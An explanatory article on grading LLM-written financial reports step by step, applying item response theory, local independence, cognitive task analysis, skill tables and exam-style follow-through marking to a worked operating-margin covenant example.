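# Scoring AI-written reports step by step with the methods of test theory and task analysis

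## A report as a chain of steps, and the test theory needed to score it

Step-by-step scoring is a way to grade reports written by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The grader marks each piece of work that went into the report instead of giving the finished report a single mark. Financial reports are a typical case, in which the model finds figures in documents, calculates with them and draws a conclusion. This is a composite task, meaning that its final result depends on several different kinds of work done in a set order. A step is any part of the task that produces a result a grader can check.

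Two older fields study such tasks in people. Psychometrics, the theory of tests, uses statistical models to estimate ability from marks. Cognitive task analysis identifies the steps a skilled person goes through. Both are useful for grading LLMs, but most psychometric models assume that, among test-takers of equal ability, the result on one question is independent of the result on another. Reports often violate this assumption because each step uses the answer to the previous one.

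### The margin example

Suppose a bank has lent money to a firm on condition that the firm's operating margin (operating profit divided by revenue) stays at 11% or above. The firm's filing shows that revenue rose from 480 million in the first year to 520 million in the second, while operating profit fell from 60 million to 52 million. A model has to extract these four figures, calculate the two margins and say whether the firm fell below 11%. The margins are 60/480 = 12.5% and 52/520 = 10.0%, so the firm fell below 11% in the second year.

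A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task, and repeated runs can differ. In the faulty run, the model reads 520 as 420. It then correctly calculates 52/420 = 12.4% and compares the result with 11%, so it reports no breach. The bank gets the wrong answer to the only question it asked. The 420 is a carried error, meaning a wrong result from one step that a later step uses as input.

Misreadings of this kind are common. Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *TreasuryQA Bench*, gave ten AI agents (models with tools for finding and opening files) 70 questions about scanned US Treasury records, each with one exact figure as its answer. About three quarters of the failed attempts ended in a wrong number, and more than a quarter of those numbers were off by a single digit. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure, at 36%. One question asked how a set of State Department appropriations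 changed from fiscal 1923 to fiscal 1924. They fell by $26,840.92, but in seven of 30 attempts the agent put the 1923 total $90,000 too low, subtracted correctly, and reported a rise of $63,159.08. Manual inspection of failures in *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) found similar mistakes, such as using the wrong row of the right table, and the paper warns that a fluent answer can still reverse the implication for an investor.

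### What one final mark leaves out

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most widely used benchmarks score only the final answer. Averaging these scores over many runs gives end-to-end accuracy, the share of runs that end in the right answer when the model does every step itself. For the margin task, the final answer is "breach" or "no breach", and the faulty run scores 0.

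So do runs that go wrong in different places. A model might read everything correctly and then divide profit by costs instead of revenue, which gives 52/468 = 11.1% and no breach. Another might get both margins right and then compare their average, 11.25%, with the requirement. In the first run the model needs to read documents better, in the second it needs the right formula, and in the third it needs to understand what the loan condition applies to. Marking each step separately shows these differences. In the table below, 1 means that the result agrees with the correct answer key, which is one of three ways to mark a step.

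| Run | Revenue, yr 1 | Revenue, yr 2 | Profit, yr 1 | Profit, yr 2 | Margin, yr 1 | Margin, yr 2 | Breach? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 read as 420 (the faulty run) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Profit divided by costs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average of the two margins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 520 read as 620 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Each row is a profile of step marks. Adding up the marks loses much of the information again, since the misreading and the wrong formula both score 4 out of 7. *From a Student's Question to the Half-Derivative* (2026), on the teaching of calculus, describes the same problem with two students whose marks on seven criteria both add up to 10. One calculates well but cannot explain what a key step means, and the other understands the construction but makes mistakes in the algebra. The paper advises against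 reporting a sum until there is evidence that the criteria measure the same thing.

The last row shows the opposite case, a right answer that follows a wrong step. Reading 520 as 620 gives a margin of 8.4%, and the model correctly reports a breach. Any second-year revenue above about 473 million leads to the right conclusion, so marking only the conclusion can never catch a misreading that is too high. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a set of synthetic reasoning problems, contains a real example. A model calculated 26,047 where the correct value was 25,913, but the next operation took the smaller of that number and −69, so the result was −69 either way.

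*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generated engineering problems with known intermediate quantities and used a program to recompute the calculations that models displayed. Depending on the model, the program flagged between 0.6% and 23.2% of correct answers for containing a calculation that did not follow from its own numbers. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they examined. The true share of correct answers with some flaw is probably higher, because the program checks only arithmetic. Wrong answers also contained correct work that a score of zero would ignore. For the four weakest models, they stated 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate values, where chance matches would account for at most 17.5%.

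There is still a case for the single mark. *Mint-Agent* (2026) gives a hypothetical answer with the right revenue, the right growth rate and an operating margin of 14.0% instead of 14.3%. Scored by criterion, it earns 2/3; under the benchmark's all-or-nothing rule, it earns 0. A bank would prefer the 0, because one wrong margin makes the report wrong. End-to-end accuracy is the right figure for deciding whether to rely on a system, but a poor one for repairing the system or predicting how it will do on other documents.

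*Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that, among other changes, wrote program code for calculations. Arithmetic errors fell from 208 to 25, but errors on questions that needed several tables went from 76 to 77. From overall accuracy alone, a repairer would see the improvement but not that the multi-table errors remained. The mix of errors also varies between benchmarks, so the repairer cannot look up a typical one. In *FinMMR* (2025), calculation errors accounted for 32 of 100 failed answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to financial questions with images. In *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark of long financial documents, pure arithmetic accounted for 5 in 100.

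### Item response theory

A profile describes one run on one filing. Conclusions about the model that should also hold for the next filing require a theory of how ability and difficulty produce marks. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that calculate the chance of passing an item from the respondent's ability and the item's properties.

An item is the smallest unit of a test that receives its own score. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, in *Testlet Response Theory and Its Applications*, distinguish an item from a question by its scoring rule. The question "What was revenue in the second year?" becomes an item when it has a rule such as "one point for 520 million, otherwise nothing." The respondent is whoever answers, in this case an LLM.

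The traditional summary of a test is the percentage of items passed, which depends on both the respondent's ability and the test's difficulty. Scoring 70% on blurred scans is a different achievement from scoring 70% on crisp, modern filings. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes average accuracy for treating all questions equally. IRT places the respondent's ability, θ (theta), and each item's difficulty, b, on the same scale. Revelle, in the textbook chapter *The "New Psychometrics"*, repeats a comparison with high jumping, where the chance of clearing the bar depends on the difference between how high someone can jump and how high the bar is.

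The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance of passing, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is 0, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a respondent passes it half the time. As θ rises, P follows an S-shaped logistic curve that approaches 1 without reaching it.

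Suppose that in the margin task a model has ability θ = 1, reading the second-year revenue has difficulty b = −1, and the second-year margin has difficulty b = 0. For the revenue, θ − b = 2, so P = 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 1/1.135 = 0.881. For the margin, θ − b = 1, so P = 0.731. Because P depends only on θ − b, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every P unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix the zero point by convention, often by setting the average ability to 0.

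Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong respondents from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a number for this, the discrimination a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If one respondent's ability is half a unit above an item's difficulty and another's is half a unit below, their chances of solving it are 56% and 44% when a = 0.5, so the item barely distinguishes them. When a = 2, their chances are 73% and 27%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) fitted this model to the results of 24 language models on logic problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. For one of their items, with b = 1.19 and a = 1.53, a language model of ability 1.2 has a 50% chance of solving it, and one of ability −1.0 has a chance of about 3%.

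One advantage of the Rasch ability over a percentage is that it better reflects the distance between scores. When items are equally difficult, the ability, measured from that difficulty, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. A nine-point rise from 50% to 59% correct therefore adds 0.36 units, while one from 90% to 99% adds 2.4.

The ranking changes less. If all respondents take the same items, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as the percentage does, because its ability estimate depends only on the number of items passed. The two-parameter model breaks ties by giving more weight to items with higher discrimination. Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968) shows that all the information about ability lies in a weighted count in which each passed item contributes its discrimination a instead of one point. The effect was small for Arkoudas and Batzoglou. On one of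 their tasks, the estimated abilities gave the same ranking as accuracy, except that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had identical accuracies, received abilities of 0.613 and 0.624. Some psychometricians reject everything beyond the Rasch model because the curves of two items cross when their discriminations differ, so one item can be harder than the other for weak respondents and easier for strong ones.

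The gain is larger when respondents have taken different items, because a common scale still allows them to be compared. This is normal with reports, as filings differ in length, layout and legibility. But a single θ cannot adequately describe a model that reads well and calculates badly, because that takes more than one ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that two models with similar overall performance can do well on different groups of questions.

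### Local independence

The curves above give the chance of passing one item. A run yields a whole set of scores, and the usual way to estimate ability is to look for the θ under which that set would have been most probable. The probability of the observed scores, seen as a function of θ, is the likelihood. For three items with scores u₁, u₂ and u₃, each 0 or 1, there are two ways to write it:

P(u₁, u₂, u₃ | θ) = P(u₁ | θ) × P(u₂ | u₁, θ) × P(u₃ | u₁, u₂, θ)

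P(u₁, u₂, u₃ | θ) = P(u₁ | θ) × P(u₂ | θ) × P(u₃ | θ)

The bar means "given". The first line is true of any scores, but it requires the chance of passing item 3 given each possible outcome on items 1 and 2, which the IRT curves do not give. They give only the factors in the second line, which is correct if the earlier scores can be left out. This assumption, called local independence, means that for respondents of equal ability, knowing the result on one item does not help predict the result on another. For the seven steps of the margin task, the second line needs seven probabilities at each level of ability, while the first needs 127.

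Birnbaum explains the assumption with an example of two items, where knowing that a respondent passed the first does not change their chance of passing the second. The assumption applies at a given θ. Scores can still be related across a whole group of models, because strong models tend to pass both items and weak ones tend to fail both, but θ already accounts for that.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that language models can violate this condition even when they get each question in a fresh session, with no memory of the previous one. If the same narrow trick solves two problems, success on one is evidence of success on the other, even among models of equal ability. They also concede that no test fully meets the condition, and treat it as an idealization that holds to varying degrees.

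The faulty run strains it much further. There the steps share more than a trick: the misread revenue is itself the input to the margin. By the answer key, the margin is wrong as soon as the revenue is wrong, barring a lucky second mistake. With the invented chances from before, 0.881 for the revenue and 0.731 for the margin, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| Revenue | Margin | Under local independence | If a misread revenue always spoils the margin |
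|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.644 | 0.731 |
| right | wrong | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| wrong | right | 0.087 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Both columns have the revenue right in 88.1% of runs and the margin right in 73.1%, so an analyst who looked at one item at a time would see no difference between the columns. But runs that get both wrong are almost four times as common as the product of the two curves implies.

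In the faulty run, one misread digit loses the model three marks, for the revenue, the margin and the conclusion, and this lowers the estimate of its ability. If all seven items had difficulty 0, four passes and three failures would put the model's ability at ln(4/3) = 0.29. If the misreading had lost only its own mark, the estimate would be ln(6/1) = 1.79. Seven marks are far too few for a useful estimate, but adding more filings does not remove the problem, because each new misreading can also make a margin and a conclusion wrong.

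## Choosing the steps: cognitive task analysis and the skill table

The seven steps of the margin task were easy to find because the task is mostly arithmetic. A fuller report on the firm would also depend on choices that credit analysts rarely write down, such as whether a one-off gain belongs in operating profit. An experienced analyst asked to list the steps would miss many of them. According to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, clinicians who teach can recall only about 30% of the decisions they have learned to make automatically, and they may fill the gaps with wrong guesses.

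### Finding the steps of expert work

Cognitive task analysis is a set of methods for identifying what experts leave out when they explain how they do a task. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide it into three phases. Researchers interview or observe an expert, work out which cues, knowledge and strategies the expert used, and set these out in a form other people can use, such as a table of difficulties, common errors and ways around them.

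The interviews go through the work piece by piece. *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation* describes interviews about placing a breathing tube in the windpipe, which covered the goal of each step, what novices find hard, how experts cope, and what experts see or feel when a step has worked. A credit analyst could similarly be asked how they know they have the right revenue figure. They might check it against the totals for the firm's divisions, a check that is missing from the seven steps.

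Experts can also think aloud while they work. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, contrast this with describing or explaining one's thinking. An explanation is easier to follow, but the expert may have constructed it for the listener. Thinking aloud, however, usually slows people down and in some tasks changes their accuracy. Interviews are more common, at least in medicine. A systematic review, *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, counted 73 uses of interviews, 27 of observation and 10 of thinking aloud.

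Experts sometimes do not know how they make a decision. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, recalls skilled machine operators who could not say which cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked certain sources of information showed that they relied on the sound of the machinery, although the sight of the product was the obvious cue.

Annett and his colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s to train workers in the steel and petrochemical industries. The method starts from goals instead of actions, because people can reach the same goal by different routes. The researcher splits the main goal into smaller ones and asks what would show that someone has reached each one, and what would happen if they failed. A "plan" gives the order of the smaller goals and any conditions, such as "if the filing restates last year's figures, use the restated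 ones." The smaller goals must not overlap, and together they must cover the main goal. Overlap is a particular problem in scoring, because a report then loses two marks for one mistake, even before the mistake affects later steps.

Steps could be split indefinitely, so the method has a stopping rule. The researcher multiplies the probability that a step fails by the cost of the failure, and stops splitting when the product is acceptably low. Suppose a missed breach costs the bank 100,000. If a model misreads the second-year revenue in 12% of runs, and a third of those misreadings hide the breach, the expected loss is 0.12 × 1/3 × 100,000 = 4,000 per report. If the model uses a calculator for the division and gets it wrong once in 2,000 runs, the expected loss is at most 50. If the bank can accept an expected loss of 500, the researcher should split the reading step further and leave the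 division as one step.

| Coarse (3 steps) | As used so far (7 steps) | Fine (23 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the figures | Revenue and profit for each year (4) | For each figure: the right statement, row, year, and digits with their unit (16) |
| Calculate the margins | Margin for each year (2) | For each margin: the formula, the division (4) |
| Judge the breach | Breach or no breach (1) | The required level, the period it covers, the comparison (3) |

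The fine version separates a wrong row from a wrong digit, which need different repairs. But a grader can't tell which error occurred from "revenue was 420 million" alone. The grader can score the fine steps only if the model must also cite the page, row and column it used.

Even a coarse split into steps can show where models differ. In *From Comprehension to Reasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used analysts' work to define three stages of financial report writing, which were correcting errors in a text, aligning statements with a database, and drawing conclusions. Of the 19 models they tested, Doubao-Seed-1.8 did best at correcting errors, GPT-5 at the data work and Kimi-K2 at the conclusions. GPT-5's scores also gave a reason to split the data work further, since it scored 88.3 for checking statements against the database but only 68.5 for applying analysts' rules to the data.

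### What a pass would prove

A list of steps doesn't tell us what passing each one would prove. If a filing contains only one revenue figure, a model that copies it has not shown that it can pick the right year. *On the structure of educational assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) describes evidence-centred design, a framework that addresses this problem by working backwards from the claim the test is meant to support. The plainest statement of the framework is in a patent application, *Portal assessment design system for educational testing* (Steinberg, Almond and Mislevy, 2005), which organizes a test around the knowledge or skill to measure, the evidence needed for it, and the situations that would elicit this evidence.

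For the margin task, the claim might be that a model can pick the right year's revenue when a filing lists several. The evidence would be that it gives 520 million for the second year, not 480 million. The task would need a filing that lists both years side by side in clear print, so that a bad scan could not cause a failure.

*Leverage Points for Improving Educational Assessment*, by Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues, divides the link from evidence to claim into an evaluative and a statistical submodel. The evaluative submodel is the scoring rule that turns an answer into a mark. The statistical submodel connects the marks to ability, for example through the IRT curves. A designer who expects carried errors can therefore deal with them in the scoring rule, the statistics, or the task itself.

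### The skill table

Many items require more than one skill. A skill table, or Q-matrix, has a row for each item and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the item requires the skill and a 0 where it does not. The table below uses six items from the margin task, with the filing supplied as a scan. The four skills are finding the right row and year, reading the digits, calculating a ratio, and applying the loan condition. Scoring follows the answer key, so a margin item also requires the skills needed to get its figures right.

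| Item | Finding | Reading | Calculating | Applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, yr 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit, yr 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit, yr 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin, yr 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin, yr 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Breach? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for finding and reading are identical. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and passes an item only if it has every skill the item requires. A model that reads perfectly but always picks the wrong row then fails all six items, and so does a model that picks the right row but misreads the digits. More filings of the same kind would not distinguish these two models, because the two columns would still match. The other skills are also hard to identify. Four skills allow 16 combinations of presence and absence, but these items can produce only four different sets of marks.

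A better design gives each skill an item of its own:

| Item | Finding | Reading | Calculating | Applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the highlighted figure from the scan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Point to the yr 2 revenue in a clean table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue, yr 2, from the scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin, yr 2, from the scan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin, yr 2, with revenue and profit supplied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
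| Breach?, with both margins supplied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Now a model that cannot find figures can still copy the highlighted one, and a model that cannot read scans can still point to the right cell. All 16 combinations of skills produce different marks. In practice, skill is a matter of degree and a capable model sometimes makes mistakes, so each column represents an ability that has to be estimated, which takes many more items than this. A drawback of supplying correct figures is that the item can't test what the model does with figures it got wrong itself.

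### Testing a decomposition

The ones and zeros in the skill table are guesses until somebody checks them against data. *Confirmatory Analyses of Componential Test Structure Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Janssen and De Boeck, 1999) summarizes two ways to check them, both described by the American psychologist Susan Embretson. In the method of subtask responses, people do the parts of a task separately as well as the whole task. In the method of complexity factors, they do only the whole task, but the items differ in features that should make particular operations harder.

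Janssen and De Boeck used subtasks to study how people find synonyms. They hypothesized that a person first generates candidate words and then evaluates them. They gave 469 Belgian pupils three tasks with the same Dutch words. In one task, the pupils listed every word that came to mind while they searched for a synonym of a word like "foggy". In another, they chose the true synonym from four options. In the third, they gave a synonym of their own. At least six weeks separated the listing task from the others, to limit the effect of memory.

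In the initial skill table, the listing task required only generation, the multiple-choice task only evaluation, and the full task both. This model fitted badly, explaining less of the relation between items than a single-ability model in all six data sets. This was partly because it treated the two abilities as unrelated when they were highly correlated. But the model that best balanced fit and simplicity also changed the listing task's entry for evaluation from 0 to 1, so that the task required both abilities. The likely reason is that people already leave out bad candidates when they list them. However, the listing and full tasks were both open-ended, unlike the multiple-choice task, and this shared answer format could have produced the same pattern.

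The margin task could go wrong in the same way. An item that asks only for operating profit may still require knowledge of the loan condition. If the filing gives profit before and after restructuring costs, choosing the right figure may depend on what the loan agreement counts as profit. The item would then need a 1 under "applying". Data from subtasks could reveal this, and some of the models that multiply the chances of the separate steps also require such data.

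### Difficulty as a sum of features

Embretson's method of complexity factors is closely related to the linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973. It keeps the Rasch curve but replaces the separate difficulty of each item with a sum:

b_j = Σ_k q_jk η_k

Here b_j is the difficulty of item j, q_jk is 1 if the item has feature k and 0 if it does not, and η_k (eta) is the amount that the feature adds to the difficulty. The q's form a table like the skill table, with features of the items in its columns. Suppose that every item starts at −1.6, a blurred scan adds 0.6, calculating a ratio adds 1.0, and having to combine two documents adds 0.4. For a model of ability θ = 1:

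| Item | Sum | b | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, blurred scan | −1.6 + 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.881 |
| Margin, blurred scan | −1.6 + 0.6 + 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.731 |
| Margin, clean filing | −1.6 + 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.832 |
| Margin, blurred scans of two documents | −1.6 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.646 |

This approach is appealing because four numbers predict the difficulty of any item made from these features, including items that no model has yet taken. The prediction is also easy to test. A tester can estimate the first three weights from revenue items on clean and blurred filings and margin items on blurred ones. Adding the weights then gives a predicted difficulty of −0.6 for a margin item on a clean filing. If its actual difficulty is 0, the same as on a blurred filing, the effects are not additive. The strict form of the approach also assumes that all items with the same features are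 equally difficult. This is rarely realistic, so researchers often add an error term for whatever the features leave out.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied this extended version to language models. MMLU is a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of every question from the answers of 1,000 open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download. They then tried to predict it from nine features of the text, including the length of the chain of reasoning, the complexity of the grammar and the rarity of the words. Together the features explained only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. On questions left out of the fitting, they explained 3.3% overall, 7.3% in science and mathematics, and 3.6% in the other subjects. Random error in the difficulty estimates cannot explain these low figures, because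 estimates from two separate halves of the models correlated at 0.99.

According to Paquin and Jain, such features typically explain 10% to 30% of the variation in difficulty for human test-takers, but only on tests whose questions are all of one kind. In their data, a question's subject alone explained 13.5%. A small neural network that encoded the whole question and its answer options explained 12.7%, which they treat as the ceiling for any prediction from the text. One small network is too little evidence for a ceiling, but the result suggests that most of the variation comes from something other than the wording, such as whether a model happens to have learned the fact.

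MMLU is not a fair test of the method for reports, because nobody wrote its questions to vary in these nine features. Janssen and De Boeck stress that the method needs items built on the hypothesized principles, and a tester can build filings that way by varying the blur, the layout and the number of documents. Even then, the tester should check each weight separately for different types of items. Paquin and Jain found that a higher share of names and other specific entities made science and mathematics questions harder but made no difference in the other subjects. Likewise, a blurred scan might add 0.6 to the difficulty of reading one figure and nothing to the difficulty of reading a figure that appears in three places.

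### Steps taken from finished reports

Interviews and experiments take time and cover few experts. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead took its criteria from finished work, using 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions. Language models broke each report down into the questions it answered and matched similar questions across reports of the same type. Wang and colleagues generally dropped questions that fewer than three reports addressed. The result has 921 questions and 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints across 99 types of report.

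Each question has several required results, each with its own checkpoints. For oil and gas producers, one question is which capabilities give the firm an advantage and whether that advantage can last. One required result is a comparison with competitors, and its checkpoints are whether the report names them and whether it gives comparable figures. A report that compares the firm only with the industry average gets no points for that result.

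A single expert report was a poor source of criteria. The typical report covered only 54% of the questions for its type, while three reports together covered 79% and ten covered 96%. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions found in the one report each task was based on, the scores of ten AI research agents rose by 10.5 points on average and their ranking changed considerably. A cognitive task analysis based on one interview probably has the same weakness.

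With the full set of questions, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 59.5 out of 100 from one LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) and 50.6 from another. These scores measure only completeness. The faulty run gave a margin of 12.4%, so it would pass a checkpoint for whether the report states a margin.

Correctness was much harder to judge. The two LLM judges agreed fairly well on the checkpoints, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On ten general rules about facts, evidence and reasoning, the median kappa was 0.16. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the checkpoints state their conditions, while the general rules leave the judge to decide what counts as "overstated". Agreement between two judges also doesn't make them right. The paper's first author, a finance graduate student, judged a sample that contained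 extra cases where the two judges disagreed, and the kappa with each judge was only 0.49 and 0.43.

### Human steps and model steps

All these methods take their steps from people or from reports written for people, and a language model may work differently. It could multiply 520 by 0.11, get 57.2, find that the profit of 52 is lower, and report a breach without calculating a margin. It could also reproduce the firm's margin from its training data. Even if the model is asked to write out its steps, those may not be the steps that produced the answer. Gull and colleagues found faulty calculations in some correct answers, which suggests that those answers did not always depend on the work shown.

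This is a serious objection to treating steps as a description of how the model thinks. But a step can also be a requirement on the report, in this case that it state the second-year margin as 10.0%. The bank has reason to require this because a loan officer can check a stated margin but not a bare "breach". Hierarchical task analysis fits this reading well because it defines the parts of a task by their goals, and Annett notes that the concept of an operation applies equally to human and machine operators. A model that multiplied 520 by 0.11 would lose a mark for leaving out the margin, which is fair if the instructions asked for it.

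If the steps are treated as requirements for the report, their scores can show that 12% of a model's reports misstate the second-year revenue, or that one model leaves out the first-year margin more often than another. The bank can use these scores to decide which figures to check by hand. The scores are not enough to conclude that the model is bad at division, or that training it on division would improve its reports. Wang and colleagues accept this limit for their own scores, which do not show whether a model omitted information because it failed to find it or because it left it out when writing.

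Conclusions about the model's process need evidence beyond the finished report. Zhu and colleagues, for example, checked which database rows and fields a model had retrieved, to catch right answers based on the wrong data. Changing the input, much as the experimenters did with the machine operators, is a stronger test. If a tester replaces 520 with 420 in the filing, and the model reports a margin of 12.4% but still reports a breach, its conclusion did not follow from that margin.

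The abilities in a skill table summarize performance and need not describe how the model produces its reports. They are useful to the extent that they predict performance on new items. A low reading score may correctly predict trouble with the next batch of scans even if nothing inside the model corresponds to a separate reading skill.

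## What it means for a step to be correct

In the faulty run, the model reported a second-year margin of 12.4% because it had misread the revenue as 420 million. A grader who checks the answer key will mark the margin wrong, because the firm's real margin was 10.0%, but one who repeats the division will mark it right, because 52/420 is 12.4%. The better mark depends on what the score is for.

### Three scores for the same run

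A strict score compares a step's result with the answer key. A follow-through score counts a step as correct if it is right given the model's own earlier results, even if those are wrong. For a correct-input score, the tester gives the model the correct results of all earlier steps and marks its result for the next step.

| Step | Model's result | Strict | Follow-through | Correct-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
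| Revenue, yr 1 | 480 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Revenue, yr 2 | 420 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit, yr 1 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Profit, yr 2 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin, yr 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin, yr 2 | 12.4% | 0 | 1 | needs a new run |
| Breach? | no breach | 0 | 1 | needs a new run |

The model loses three marks for the misread digit under strict scoring, but only the extraction mark under follow-through scoring. The correct-input column has two gaps because the faulty run doesn't show what the model would have done with the right second-year revenue. To fill them, the tester has to prompt the model again, giving it a profit of 52 million and a revenue of 520 million for the second-year margin, and both correct margins for the conclusion. All three scores are the same for the other five steps, because the four extraction steps have no earlier steps to correct and the model already had the right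 inputs for the first-year margin.

A loan officer who wants to copy the margin into a file needs the strict score, because 12.4% is false however the model arrived at it. An engineer who wants to know what to repair learns more from the follow-through score, which marks the division as correct and the reading of the scan as wrong. The correct-input score estimates how well the calculation and the conclusion would work if someone fixed the extraction, for example by replacing the scans with a database.

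Follow-through scoring also separates two runs that both scored 4 out of 7 against the answer key. The run that misread a figure now scores 6, and the run that used the wrong formula (profit divided by costs) scores 5. The second run's two margins are still wrong, but it gains a mark for "no breach", which follows from its margin of 11.1%.

A follow-through score can also be lower than a strict one. Suppose the model reads 420, calculates a margin of 12.4% and reports a breach. The conclusion matches the answer key, so it passes strict scoring, but it fails follow-through scoring because it contradicts the margin the model calculated. The model might have copied the conclusion from a note elsewhere in the filing, or guessed.

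Neither of the two newer scores rewards a model for noticing its own mistakes. If the filing's text says that revenue grew by 8%, a careful analyst who had written down 480 and then 420 would see the contradiction and look again. The follow-through score gives full marks for carrying on without checking, and the correct-input score removes the contradiction before the model can find it. Strict scoring does reward a model for correcting the mistake, because its figures then match the key.

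### Error carried forward in school examinations

Mathematics examiners face the same choice with every question that has several parts, and many give follow-through marks, also called "error carried forward". The *Mark Scheme* (2021) for a statistics exam from AQA, an English exam board, defines these as marks for correct working after a mistake in an earlier step. A later scheme (AQA, 2022) lists both "follow through" and its opposite, "correct answer only", so the examiner can choose between strict and follow-through scoring for each mark.

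The practice exists because a mark should reflect a skill. *2013 Foundation Exam Answers 1* (2018), a set of Scottish marking instructions, has the main principle of giving credit for demonstrated skills. It requires markers to accept the answer to one part, even if it is wrong, as the basis for the parts that depend on it.

In a three-mark question from Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), for example, candidates have to rewrite 2x² + 20x + 3 in the form p(x + q)² + r, and the correct answer is 2(x + 5)² − 47. A candidate who takes out the factor 2 incorrectly and writes 2(x² + 20x) + 3 loses the first mark. If the candidate then correctly completes the square for this wrong expression and reaches 2(x + 10)² − 197, they still earn the other two marks, whereas a grader who looked only at the last line would give none.

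Examiners refuse this credit in several situations, most importantly when the error makes the rest of the question easier. Under the Scottish rules, markers read everything after an error but give marks only if the work is about as difficult as in the model solution. In one of their examples, a candidate who has to solve x² + 5x + 7 = 9x + 4 drops the square while collecting terms, writes x − 4x + 3 = 0 and gets x = 1. The candidate receives no mark for solving this equation, because it is no longer a quadratic. Another candidate makes the same slip but then writes (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0 and gets full marks, because these are the factors of the intended quadratic.

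The Scottish Qualifications Authority's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) gives markers a cross-tick for a mark earned by following through from an error, and a double cross-tick for correct work that earns no mark because an earlier error made it too easy.

Mark schemes differ more on impossible values. An International Baccalaureate (IB) mark scheme, *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ2 SL markscheme*, withholds the mark for a final answer if an error has led to an impossible value, such as a probability greater than 1, because the candidate should have noticed it. Another IB scheme, *Mathematical studies paper 1 SL markscheme*, extends this to negative distances and answers that are wrong by orders of magnitude. But on one trigonometry question, Qualifications Scotland tells markers not to penalize impossible sines and cosines (those outside the range from −1 to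 1).

Exam boards also differ on when work based on an earlier error can earn marks. Under the International Baccalaureate rules, a student who uses a wrong result from part (a) in part (b) can still earn full marks for part (b). Within a single part, however, work that uses an error can earn marks only for method, not for accuracy. Marking instructions from the University of Glasgow allow marks for later work after a slip in arithmetic or copying, but not after a serious conceptual error.

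In "show that" questions, the exam paper prints the result that candidates must reach. Qualifications Scotland normally doesn't give the last mark in these questions as a follow-through, which is a mark for correct work that builds on an earlier error. A candidate who has made an error can't reach the printed result by valid work, and the mismatch shows that something has gone wrong.

### An answer key that depends on the model's own figures

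To give follow-through marks to thousands of reports, a program needs these rules in a form it can apply. Let x stand for the correct results of the earlier steps, x̂ for the model's own results, and f for what the step should do with them. Let y be the model's result in the original run, and y′ its result when it works from x, which takes a new run if x̂ is wrong. Allowing for rounding, the three scores are:

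strict = 1 if y = f(x), otherwise 0

follow-through = 1 if y = f(x̂), otherwise 0

correct-input = 1 if y′ = f(x), otherwise 0

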